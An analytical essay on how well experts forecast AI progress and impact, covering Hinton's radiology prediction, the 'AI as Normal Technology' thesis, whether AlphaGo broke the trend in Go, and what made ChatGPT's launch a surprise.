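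The other famous forecast, about medicine, came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then saying it might take ten. Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers and that nobody objected.

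The ten years are now almost up. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and employers cannot find enough of them. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic adopted the technology eagerly and uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect. Yet its radiology staff has grown by 55 percent since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

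Quiroz-Gutierrez gives several reasons. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. AI has also helped make scans cheaper and quicker, which adds to demand. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

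Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, a narrower claim that is harder to score. Eight years after Hinton's forecast, a trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that deep learning still could not do what a radiologist does. But Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, in slides for a talk on AI and the economy, that the profession's growth did not seem to depend on any identified ability in which radiologists outperform AI. Both could be right if the doctor meant the whole job and Narayanan meant the parts of it that researchers have tested.

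The carmakers expected a capability too soon, whereas Hinton's advice would have been bad even if the machines had read scans perfectly by 2021. Like Yudkowsky's examples, both cases show that well-informed people can get the timing badly wrong. But both are famous because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Why effects lag behind inventions

Radiology fits a general theory of delay that two Princeton University computer scientists put forward in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025). They class AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society too, but over decades.

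"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, splits AI progress into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require changes to organisations, customs and laws.

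Law illustrates these limits. A language model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from the exam, and a product that invents court cases is of little use to them. Once a dependable product exists, lawyers have to learn what to trust it with. Firms may then have to reorganise their work, and courts may have to change their rules. A better model helps make the product useful and dependable, but it does little to speed up the changes at firms and courts. The classic precedent is the electric motor. Factories gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with one, and the large gains came decades later, when owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity.

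Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They predict slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they said that neither the disappointment over GPT-5 that summer nor any breakthrough the next day should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. They admit that many readers find its core almost tautological. Its one falsifiable claim is that the delays will last for decades, even for software that anyone with a phone can open.

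The theory supports Moschella's policy less than it seems to. He assumed that AI's dangers would arrive as gradually as its benefits. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt AI. Like Moschella, they oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies, but their reason is that society can strengthen its defences. They also think rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. That supports Moschella's doubt that any country can keep a decisive lead, but it leaves less time to prepare those defences.

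### Users, firms and profits

Whether AI adoption is slow depends on the measure. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide. Moschella's remarks about Alexa and Siri gave no reason to expect that many.

Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed ChatGPT's early growth to 100 million users in two months. The usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. They noted that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users. They were right that two months of curiosity proved little, but it is much harder to explain the growth since then that way.

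Their better objection is that user counts don't measure how much people use AI or what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12 percent had asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2023. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but its share of working hours is between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy* (2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3 percent of working-age Americans regularly used AI tools in 2025, which placed the country 24th in the world.

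Firms are moving more slowly than individuals. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, on the same Census Bureau question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). At that rate of half a percentage point a month, 50 percent of firms would be using AI by early 2031. But most firms are small, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI may be quite different.

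*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 percent. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because adoption rose while the most direct measure of impact did not. But that share doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1 percent of its profit to 10 percent would count the same in both years.

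### Which speed is in dispute?

In 2022 Moschella doubted the speed of both AI's capability gains and its impact. By 2025 he had mostly dropped the first doubt but kept the second. Narayanan and Kapoor say their doubt was always about impact. That is true of their theory, but they have also made claims about capability, which have fared worse. At least one sympathetic commentary, *Lab vs. Life*, reads *AI as Normal Technology* as partly an argument about capability, in which benchmarks lead people to overestimate how fast AI has been advancing.

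In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter that the gains from building ever larger language models might already be over. In May 2026 they and three colleagues acknowledged "mounting evidence" that AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) then found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Donating isn't necessarily against a person's interests, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, but it makes the prediction look much less likely to hold.

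Their third and more important claim, in September 2025, was that they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. A year later, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was "starting to happen across the industry". He runs one of the companies concerned, so his statement doesn't settle the matter.

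This view has held up well as a claim about impact. Radiologists are in demand, most firms do not use AI, and most of those surveyed report no effect on profit. Because the view concerns impact rather than capability, it is compatible with every benchmark score that the other side cites, and flat profits in 2026 are no evidence that the next model will be weak.

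## Was AlphaGo a decade early?

Whether AI sped up or slowed down after AlphaGo depends partly on how far ahead of schedule AlphaGo was. In March 2026, ten years after the match in Seoul, Hassabis wrote that the program had reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". This is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2016, because experts who expected the win to take ten years may still have thought it possible in two. Others have claimed a longer gap. CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, wrote in a review of 2016's AI news that most AI experts had thought the win was another 15 to 20 years off, but it cited no forecast.

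### The forecasts on record

Before DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui in January 2016, few people had predicted when a computer would beat humans at Go. The most pessimistic forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years, or even longer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote this as a mistaken forecast.

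Two forecasts from 2014 came closer. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told *Wired* "maybe ten years". The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one dan (a grade for strong players) a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Miles Brundage reported two more optimistic forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* on 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee began. Brundage was then a doctoral student and later worked on policy at OpenAI. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, had extended the trend in playing strength and concluded that programs would overtake people in four years. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage at a conference in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five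 years away.

Before the announcement, users of Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities for future events, put the chance that a computer would win at Go during 2016 at about 20 percent.

| Forecaster | Year | Method | Date implied | Error, counting from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Personal judgement | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Trend extrapolation | 2015 | 1 year too early |
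| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Personal judgement | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Trend extrapolation | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Personal judgement | 2020 at the latest | None |
| Metaculus users | By January 2016 | Pooled probabilities | 20 percent for 2016 | One event cannot score it |

Only Coulom and Bostrom predicted a wait of about a decade. They made their predictions in 2014, so AlphaGo arrived about eight years earlier than they expected, or seven if the milestone is the defeat of the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses that match to date superhuman play and estimates that AI took more than 30 years to get there from beginner level.

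Two people's views don't show what "many experts" thought, and Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey expert opinion on Go. He wrote that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before the announcement. He also cited Alex Champandard, who recalled that game AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

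Brundage's examples also need some caution. He published Bowling's remark only after Fan Hui's loss was public, so it is not a recorded forecast. He was also looking for people who had been right, and Yamashita may have been one of several programmers who drew such lines.

Bostrom's estimate of a decade is odd for a different reason. His own rate of one dan a year suggests an earlier date. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional of the top grade, 9-dan, with a four-stone handicap, meaning the program got four free moves at the start. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a four-stone handicap as three and a half grades and a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, which puts Crazy Stone at about five and a half dan. At one dan a year, it would have caught up with the top professionals in about 2017.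 One game against a player long past his best is thin evidence, and rating systems differ, but the trend Bostrom cited did not clearly point to 2024.

The Metaculus forecast wasn't very pessimistic either. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening each year until it does, its median date is about three years away.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The case that people could have foreseen AlphaGo rests on how its strength rose with computing power, and that depends on how it searched. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combined the policy network's suggestions with the value network's estimates by running a large number of simulations before every move. Each simulation worked as follows:

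1. AlphaGo started at the current position and followed a line of play through moves it had already examined. At each turn it chose the move with the highest value of *Q + u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move and *N* is the number of times AlphaGo had already tried it.
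2. On reaching a position it had not examined, AlphaGo judged it in two ways. It asked the value network for an estimate, and it played the game out to the end with quick, rough moves. It then averaged the two results.
3. It used that average to update *Q* for every move along the line.

At first the bonus steered the search towards moves that a strong human might play. As *N* grew, the bonus shrank and the search relied more on the simulations' results. When its time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

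With more processors, AlphaGo could run more simulations in the same time. It ran the search on ordinary processors (CPUs) and the neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. But extra hardware brings diminishing returns, because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move the program looks ahead.

Researchers measure playing strength with Elo ratings. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the stronger one should win a share of their games equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A player 200 points ahead should win about 76 percent of games, and a player 400 points ahead about 91 percent. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go and 242 in chess. They cite engineering experiments to argue that the computing power caused the gains.

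### Brundage's adjustments

Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than it looked. He wanted people to adjust for three inputs before calling it a jump.

The most important factor was hardware. The smallest version DeepMind tested had 48 CPUs and one GPU, and Brundage judged it only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program. The largest had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program he could find. He argued that a field has several states of the art at once, depending on the resources available. Comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore mixes up what a small team can do on a modest computer and what a company can do on a huge one.

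He also pointed out that AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games played on an internet Go server. DeepMind hoped to train a version entirely by self-play, but until it did, nobody could tell how much those games had helped.

The last adjustment was for effort. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, including researchers who knew both Go and Go programming very well. Facebook had one or two people working on its Go program, darkforest. Brundage argued that we should expect faster progress when a large team of experts takes on a problem that a handful of people had worked on before.

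He added that DeepMind's comparison left out the newest rivals, which had also begun to use neural networks. The best version of darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on the same server in January 2016. computer-go.info lists much the same causes for the rise of Go programs: neural networks from late 2014, cheap access to many processors, and sponsorship by big companies.

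Brundage concluded that people should be only "slightly" less impressed, and allowed that AlphaGo might have arrived a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. But that trend came from small teams with small computers, and anyone could have expected faster progress once a big company put in money and people. His argument is the main statement of the third view, that the inputs explain the surprise.

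AI may still advance quickly. Hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, which suggested to Brundage that human skill covers only a narrow part of the possible range. He wrote that if DeepMind had waited ten or twenty years, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

### What the ratings show

Silver and colleagues published ratings for Crazy Stone and for AlphaGo on different hardware, so we can check how much the hardware contributed to AlphaGo's strength.

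| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, main single-machine version | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

At first sight, the figures support Brundage. The smallest AlphaGo was 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win about 81 percent of games, and the newest version of Zen may have been closer to AlphaGo. Extra hardware added 987 points. By this calculation, hardware accounts for about four fifths of the gap between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo.

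But more than half of those 987 points came from the second GPU. The cluster mattered much less, since the largest version was only 278 points stronger than a single machine with eight GPUs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the gain from the cluster at around 200 points. The eight-GPU machine, which a well-funded hobbyist could have bought, was about as strong as Fan Hui and won DeepMind's tournament against other programs.

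A GPU would have been little use to Crazy Stone, which had no neural network to run on it. GPUs helped AlphaGo because DeepMind had found a method that could use them, so the contributions of the hardware and the method are hard to separate. The biggest version of Facebook's program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, but still played only at the level of a strong amateur.

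The figures from Thompson and colleagues also suggest that hardware alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points higher. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that gap would take more than 80,000 times as much computing power, and DeepMind's cluster was nowhere near that much more powerful than Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs. The comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings are not on quite the same scale. Still, differences in computing power explained 49 percent of the variation among Go programs, compared with 88 percent in chess.

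None of this includes the computing power DeepMind used for training, which took dozens of GPUs several weeks. Including it would strengthen Brundage's case, because rivals could not easily match that much computing power.

Later versions weakened his first two adjustments. AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie in 2017, ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, whereas the version that beat Lee used 48. DeepMind rated Master more than 1,100 points higher. AlphaGo Zero, announced that October, learned without any human games and beat the Lee version 100–0. So the human games were not essential, and a better method could do more with fewer chips during play. His adjustment for effort has held up best, because a large team with a generous budget for experiments found a much better way to use hardware that others could have bought.

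### Did Go programs jump anyway?

One reply to Brundage accepts everything he says about the inputs. Adjusted performance may be the right measure of how good DeepMind's ideas were, but Lee played the actual program, with all its processors. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, which names Yudkowsky as a defender of this position, quotes the argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". AlphaGo had many technical forerunners, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

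Inputs also explain a surprise only if people could have known about them in time. None of the forecasts in the first table included a company putting 15 to 20 people and a large computer cluster to work on Go. Champandard's colleagues came closest, but they said only what would happen if Google tried, not that it would try. An attentive observer could have known by late 2015 that Google and Facebook were both interested in Go, but by then AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui or was about to. Brundage proposed that researchers regularly publish forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware, so that after a sudden investment people could turn to the forecast for that level instead of being surprised.

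AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has a standard way to measure such a jump. It extends the past trend to the date of the new result, subtracts the expected value from the actual one and divides the difference by the past yearly rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. It has made 100 years' progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

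The investigation covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced large, clear jumps, including nuclear weapons, which delivered roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The group picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so these figures are at best an upper limit on how common jumps are. Neither of its two AI cases showed a jump of more than ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, for which the group had only two years of earlier results.

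Go is not among the 21 areas, so the study did not establish whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity. AI Impacts' general scepticism about large jumps in AI does not settle this either. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the group has seen no argument that convinces it to expect such a jump, but calls the question open.

Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs have improved by an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. By a rough calculation from that rate, with Crazy Stone as the baseline, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about 14 years ahead of the trend, the eight-GPU version about 11 and the smallest version three. The first two would count as moderate discontinuities. The average includes AlphaGo's own successors, so the earlier rate was probably lower and AlphaGo further ahead of the trend.

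AlphaGo's lead looks smaller when measured in handicap stones. Single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77 percent of the games, which makes it at least three and a half grades stronger, or about four years ahead at Bostrom's rate of one dan a year. Yudkowsky's 2016 remark that AlphaGo was at least ten years ahead of the trend therefore fails on this scale, although it holds on another common one.

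### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated whether AI advances in jumps. The question matters well beyond Go because if very capable AI arrives suddenly, people will have little chance to learn from slightly weaker versions.

Christiano expected a more gradual path. He argued that before anyone builds a system that can do something important, someone will usually have built one that does it slightly worse, and people will already be making money from it. In 2018 he had made a testable prediction based on this view, that world economic output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, so the dispute was more about how abruptly growth would speed up than about whether AI would transform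 the economy.

Yudkowsky thought that a small addition to existing methods could greatly change what a system can do, and AlphaGo was one of his examples. It is a good example of a jump in one capability, but whether we can infer much from it about more valuable technologies depends on why the jump happened.

According to Christiano's reasoning, large jumps are most likely where few people have been working. Strong Go programs had little commercial value, and before 2014 small teams or single programmers wrote them. If there had been good money in it, somebody would probably have built a program between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo in strength, and progress would have been smoother. Chess, which attracted more work for longer, fits this explanation, but one game is not enough to confirm it. The explanation is also of limited use for forecasting, because it shows where a jump is possible but not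 when a company will decide to spend the money.

### Forecasts of the match

By the time AlphaGo met Lee, people had much better evidence than they had before January. An AI expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) responded to the January announcement by saying that superhuman play now seemed quite likely to be within reach. Most observers still expected Lee to win, and Lee expected to win by a landslide.

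DeepMind had measured versions of AlphaGo with two seconds of thinking time a move. Brundage extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, closer to what AlphaGo would have in Seoul, and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He assumed that extra computing would keep raising the rating at the same rate, but acknowledged that it might not. Since DeepMind was also improving the program, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance". DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739, about 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui.

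The forecasting websites also favored AlphaGo. On 8 March, Good Judgment Open, a public site run by a company that employs superforecasters, put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 65 percent. Metaculus had it at 64 percent. Both figures had been fairly steady for weeks.

Yudkowsky remembered the forecasts differently. During the 2021 debate he said that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee, and that he had not disagreed at the time. He said he had "bet with them and then updated afterwards", and used this to argue that even the best forecasters had missed AlphaGo. A reader quoted the two websites' figures and called his statement false. Another pointed out that if the forecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, the episode was a reason to trust forecasters a little more and him a little less.

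Yudkowsky answered that anyone could take part on either site, and that he had meant superforecasters. He linked to a comment by one of them, which he thought he might have read at the time, but said this memory could be false. He had bet his own money on the match and advised others to do so, and would be surprised to have misremembered it that badly. His critic accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a smaller group, but noted that over 80 percent of the forecasters on Metaculus had given AlphaGo more than a 20 percent chance.

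A single comment can't show what superforecasters believed in general, and neither side produced an average for them alone. Someone else in the discussion suggested that the 20 percent came from the older Metaculus question about 2016, where the forecast had risen to about 90 percent after DeepMind announced the defeat of Fan Hui. Yudkowsky did not confirm this. If the suggestion is right, he remembered a real surprise but associated it with the wrong match. Forecasters had changed their minds in January, and by March AlphaGo was the favourite on both sites.

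## What was new in ChatGPT: the model, the interface or the attention

AlphaGo surprised people by beating a professional, which no program had done before. It is less clear whether ChatGPT surprised them in November 2022 because of its abilities, its ease of use, or the number of other people who were suddenly talking about it.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to developers in 2020. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, mostly from text on the internet. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. It could summarise articles and answer questions, but it continued whatever a user typed as if it were the start of a document, so an instruction might produce more instructions. Skilled users avoided this with "few-shot" prompts, which begin with a few worked examples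 so that the most likely continuation is the answer they want.

In January 2022 OpenAI gave developers InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
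2. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. From rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated anything in this step.

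Researchers can repeat the second and third steps with the improved model. The third step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from a score, much as AlphaGo learned from games against itself. AlphaGo's score depended on who won the game, but here the score is a reward model's prediction of what people will like. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said this training had no source of truth to check answers against. It also blamed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

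In early 2022, OpenAI finished training a newer base model in what it called the GPT-3.5 series. On 28 November it released text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model for developers. According to the data company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat (2022), the previous version had learned only from human demonstrations and highly rated samples, while the new one was also trained with reinforcement learning.

ChatGPT followed two days later. To train it, people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples. Trainers then ranked alternative replies taken from their conversations with the chatbot. The free web page where anyone could talk to it was also new.

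### Why OpenAI's staff expected little

Many people at OpenAI thought they were releasing an old model with a new front end. On an OpenAI podcast (2025) with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, one speaker recalled that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" on tests of capability. The difference was an interface that needed less careful prompting.

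Some of OpenAI's customers were chatting with its models before ChatGPT. Contractors sorted a sample of customers' prompts to an early InstructGPT by purpose and classed 8.4 percent as chat. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) writes that OpenAI had watched developers enjoy talking to the model on a test page and decided to build a demo around that. The demo's working name was "Chat With GPT-3.5".

OpenAI nearly didn't release the demo. Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that the company shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff. The night before the launch, according to the podcast, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to expect no more than one Twitter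 thread with 5,000 likes, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it, according to an account Willison quotes.

The speaker also recalls on the podcast how his view changed day by day. On the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he thought the craze would fade. By the fourth he believed ChatGPT would change the world. Altman took longer to reach that view, and told the company's Christmas party a few weeks later that interest would fade.

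Most of these stories come from after the launch, and an accidental hit makes a better story than a planned one. But they agree with what Altman wrote on launch day, when he called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release" and predicted in the same thread that language interfaces would be a big deal. John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, also expected people to find it intuitive and thought it would gain a following, though a far smaller one than it did. So by their own accounts, at least two people at OpenAI thought the interface mattered, but they underestimated how much and how soon.

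### What the extra training changed

The staff's description undersells the model. GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks as ChatGPT, but only for people who knew how to prompt it. Someone who typed a plain request and got a useless answer had no reason to think GPT-3 could do better.

Ouyang and colleagues' results show roughly how much of the improvement a skilled user could have had without the new training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. On the Elo scale used for Go programs, these are leads of about 300 and 155 points. The better prompt therefore closed about half the gap, and training accounted for the rest, though an expert might have closed more with prompts written for each task. The judges came from the group whose preferences InstructGPT was trained on,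 but contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar results.

The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, also beat the full-size GPT-3. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. A user would notice that improvement in reliability whatever the interface.

The training probably did more to bring out abilities GPT-3 already had than to create new ones. InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes in other languages, although its extra training contained very few examples of either. But ordinary users get no benefit from an ability they can't access. In 2024 Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, had gained about 100 Elo points since its release, mostly from this later stage of training.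 A lead of that size means people prefer the newer version's answer about 64 percent of the time. It would be odd to leave such gains out of a measure of AI progress just because the base model was the same.

A chat window wasn't enough by itself either. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had come out months before ChatGPT and flopped. Meta then released Galactica, a language model for science, and took it down after three days, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. VentureBeat's reporter, who had been upset by Galactica's antisemitic output, asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes on its first day and was glad to find safeguards. They were far from complete, since another user got it to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. Still, OpenAI credited human feedback with greatly reducing harmful and false answers, and that reduction probably helped it keep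 ChatGPT online.

ChatGPT also handled some questions that related models had gotten wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had reported that InstructGPT could miss false premises, and in OpenAI's Columbus example ChatGPT caught one. OpenAI chose that example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT caught false premises.

The age of the capability depends on which part we count. When ChatGPT launched, the GPT-3.5 base model was several months old, and developers had been able to give instructions to InstructGPT since January. But if Scale AI's description is right, the most similar model available to developers, a GPT-3.5 model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, had come out only two days earlier.

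### Counting the users

Estimates of ChatGPT's early audience vary by a factor of three. The bank UBS used web traffic to estimate 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Khaleej Times cites two people familiar with the figures, who said ChatGPT had just over 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day two months after launch. OpenAI published neither number. Neither is certain, because traffic data may count one person on a phone and a laptop as two, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Even the lower figure implies much faster growth than Instagram's, which took almost a year to reach 10 million users.

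These counts all understate demand, because some people who tried to use ChatGPT couldn't get in. OpenAI ran short of processors and database connections, and the service was often down.

Some commentators took the rush of users as evidence about capability. Prakash, in *Artificial intelligence like ChatGPT is on the brink of an ‘iPhone moment’*, reports a Bank of America note that said both that ChatGPT had reached its first million users nine days faster than TikTok and that language models' abilities were developing at "warp speed". For the second claim, the bank cited the models' 1,900-fold growth in size in under four years. But size is a poor measure of ability, as the small InstructGPT had shown by beating a model more than a hundred times bigger.

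### When forecasters changed their dates

If ChatGPT was a leap in capability, AI forecasters should have changed their forecasts in December 2022. Two long-running Metaculus questions help to check this. One is about when the public will know of a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do four set tasks, which include language tasks and playing a video game. The other is about a general AI that meets a much higher standard.

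The blog New Savanna occasionally logged the median date for the easier question and reproduced the log in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). The first and last rows below come from other users' reports.

| Date of reading | Median date for weakly general AI | Releases since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2022 | About 2042 | |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 |
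| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | Gato |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | ChatGPT |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | GPT-4 |

The median forecast fell by about thirteen years in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT. In an April post, New Savanna (2022) relayed the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation for the first drop, which he linked to DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla work on balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could both chat and play video games. One forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 on that news, having mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one system for such a mixture of tasks.

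ChatGPT had much less effect at first. The median had been somewhere in 2028 at the end of October, so it moved by about a year at most, and New Savanna said the release had changed it little, if at all. But that reading came only nine days after the launch. The median had fallen by more than two more years by 24 March 2023, when *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) reported the new dates. GPT-4 had come out ten days earlier, so the readings can't separate a delayed reaction to ChatGPT from a quick one to GPT-4.

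The median forecast for the harder Metaculus question moved more after ChatGPT, from 2040 at the end of October 2022 to roughly 2033 in March 2023. So Metaculus users had anticipated much of the progress towards weakly general AI, but over that winter they still changed their view of what would come after it.

These medians were also not very stable. The date for weakly general AI was 2032 in 2020 and had drifted to 2047 by October 2021, so much of the drop in April 2022 only reversed that drift. The number of forecasters also rose from 284 to 354 in a month during the excitement, and the newcomers may have predicted earlier dates. The forecasts were inconsistent with each other, too. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post pointed out that Metaculus forecast superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI, although its other two dates put ordinary general AI nearly eight years after weakly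 general AI.

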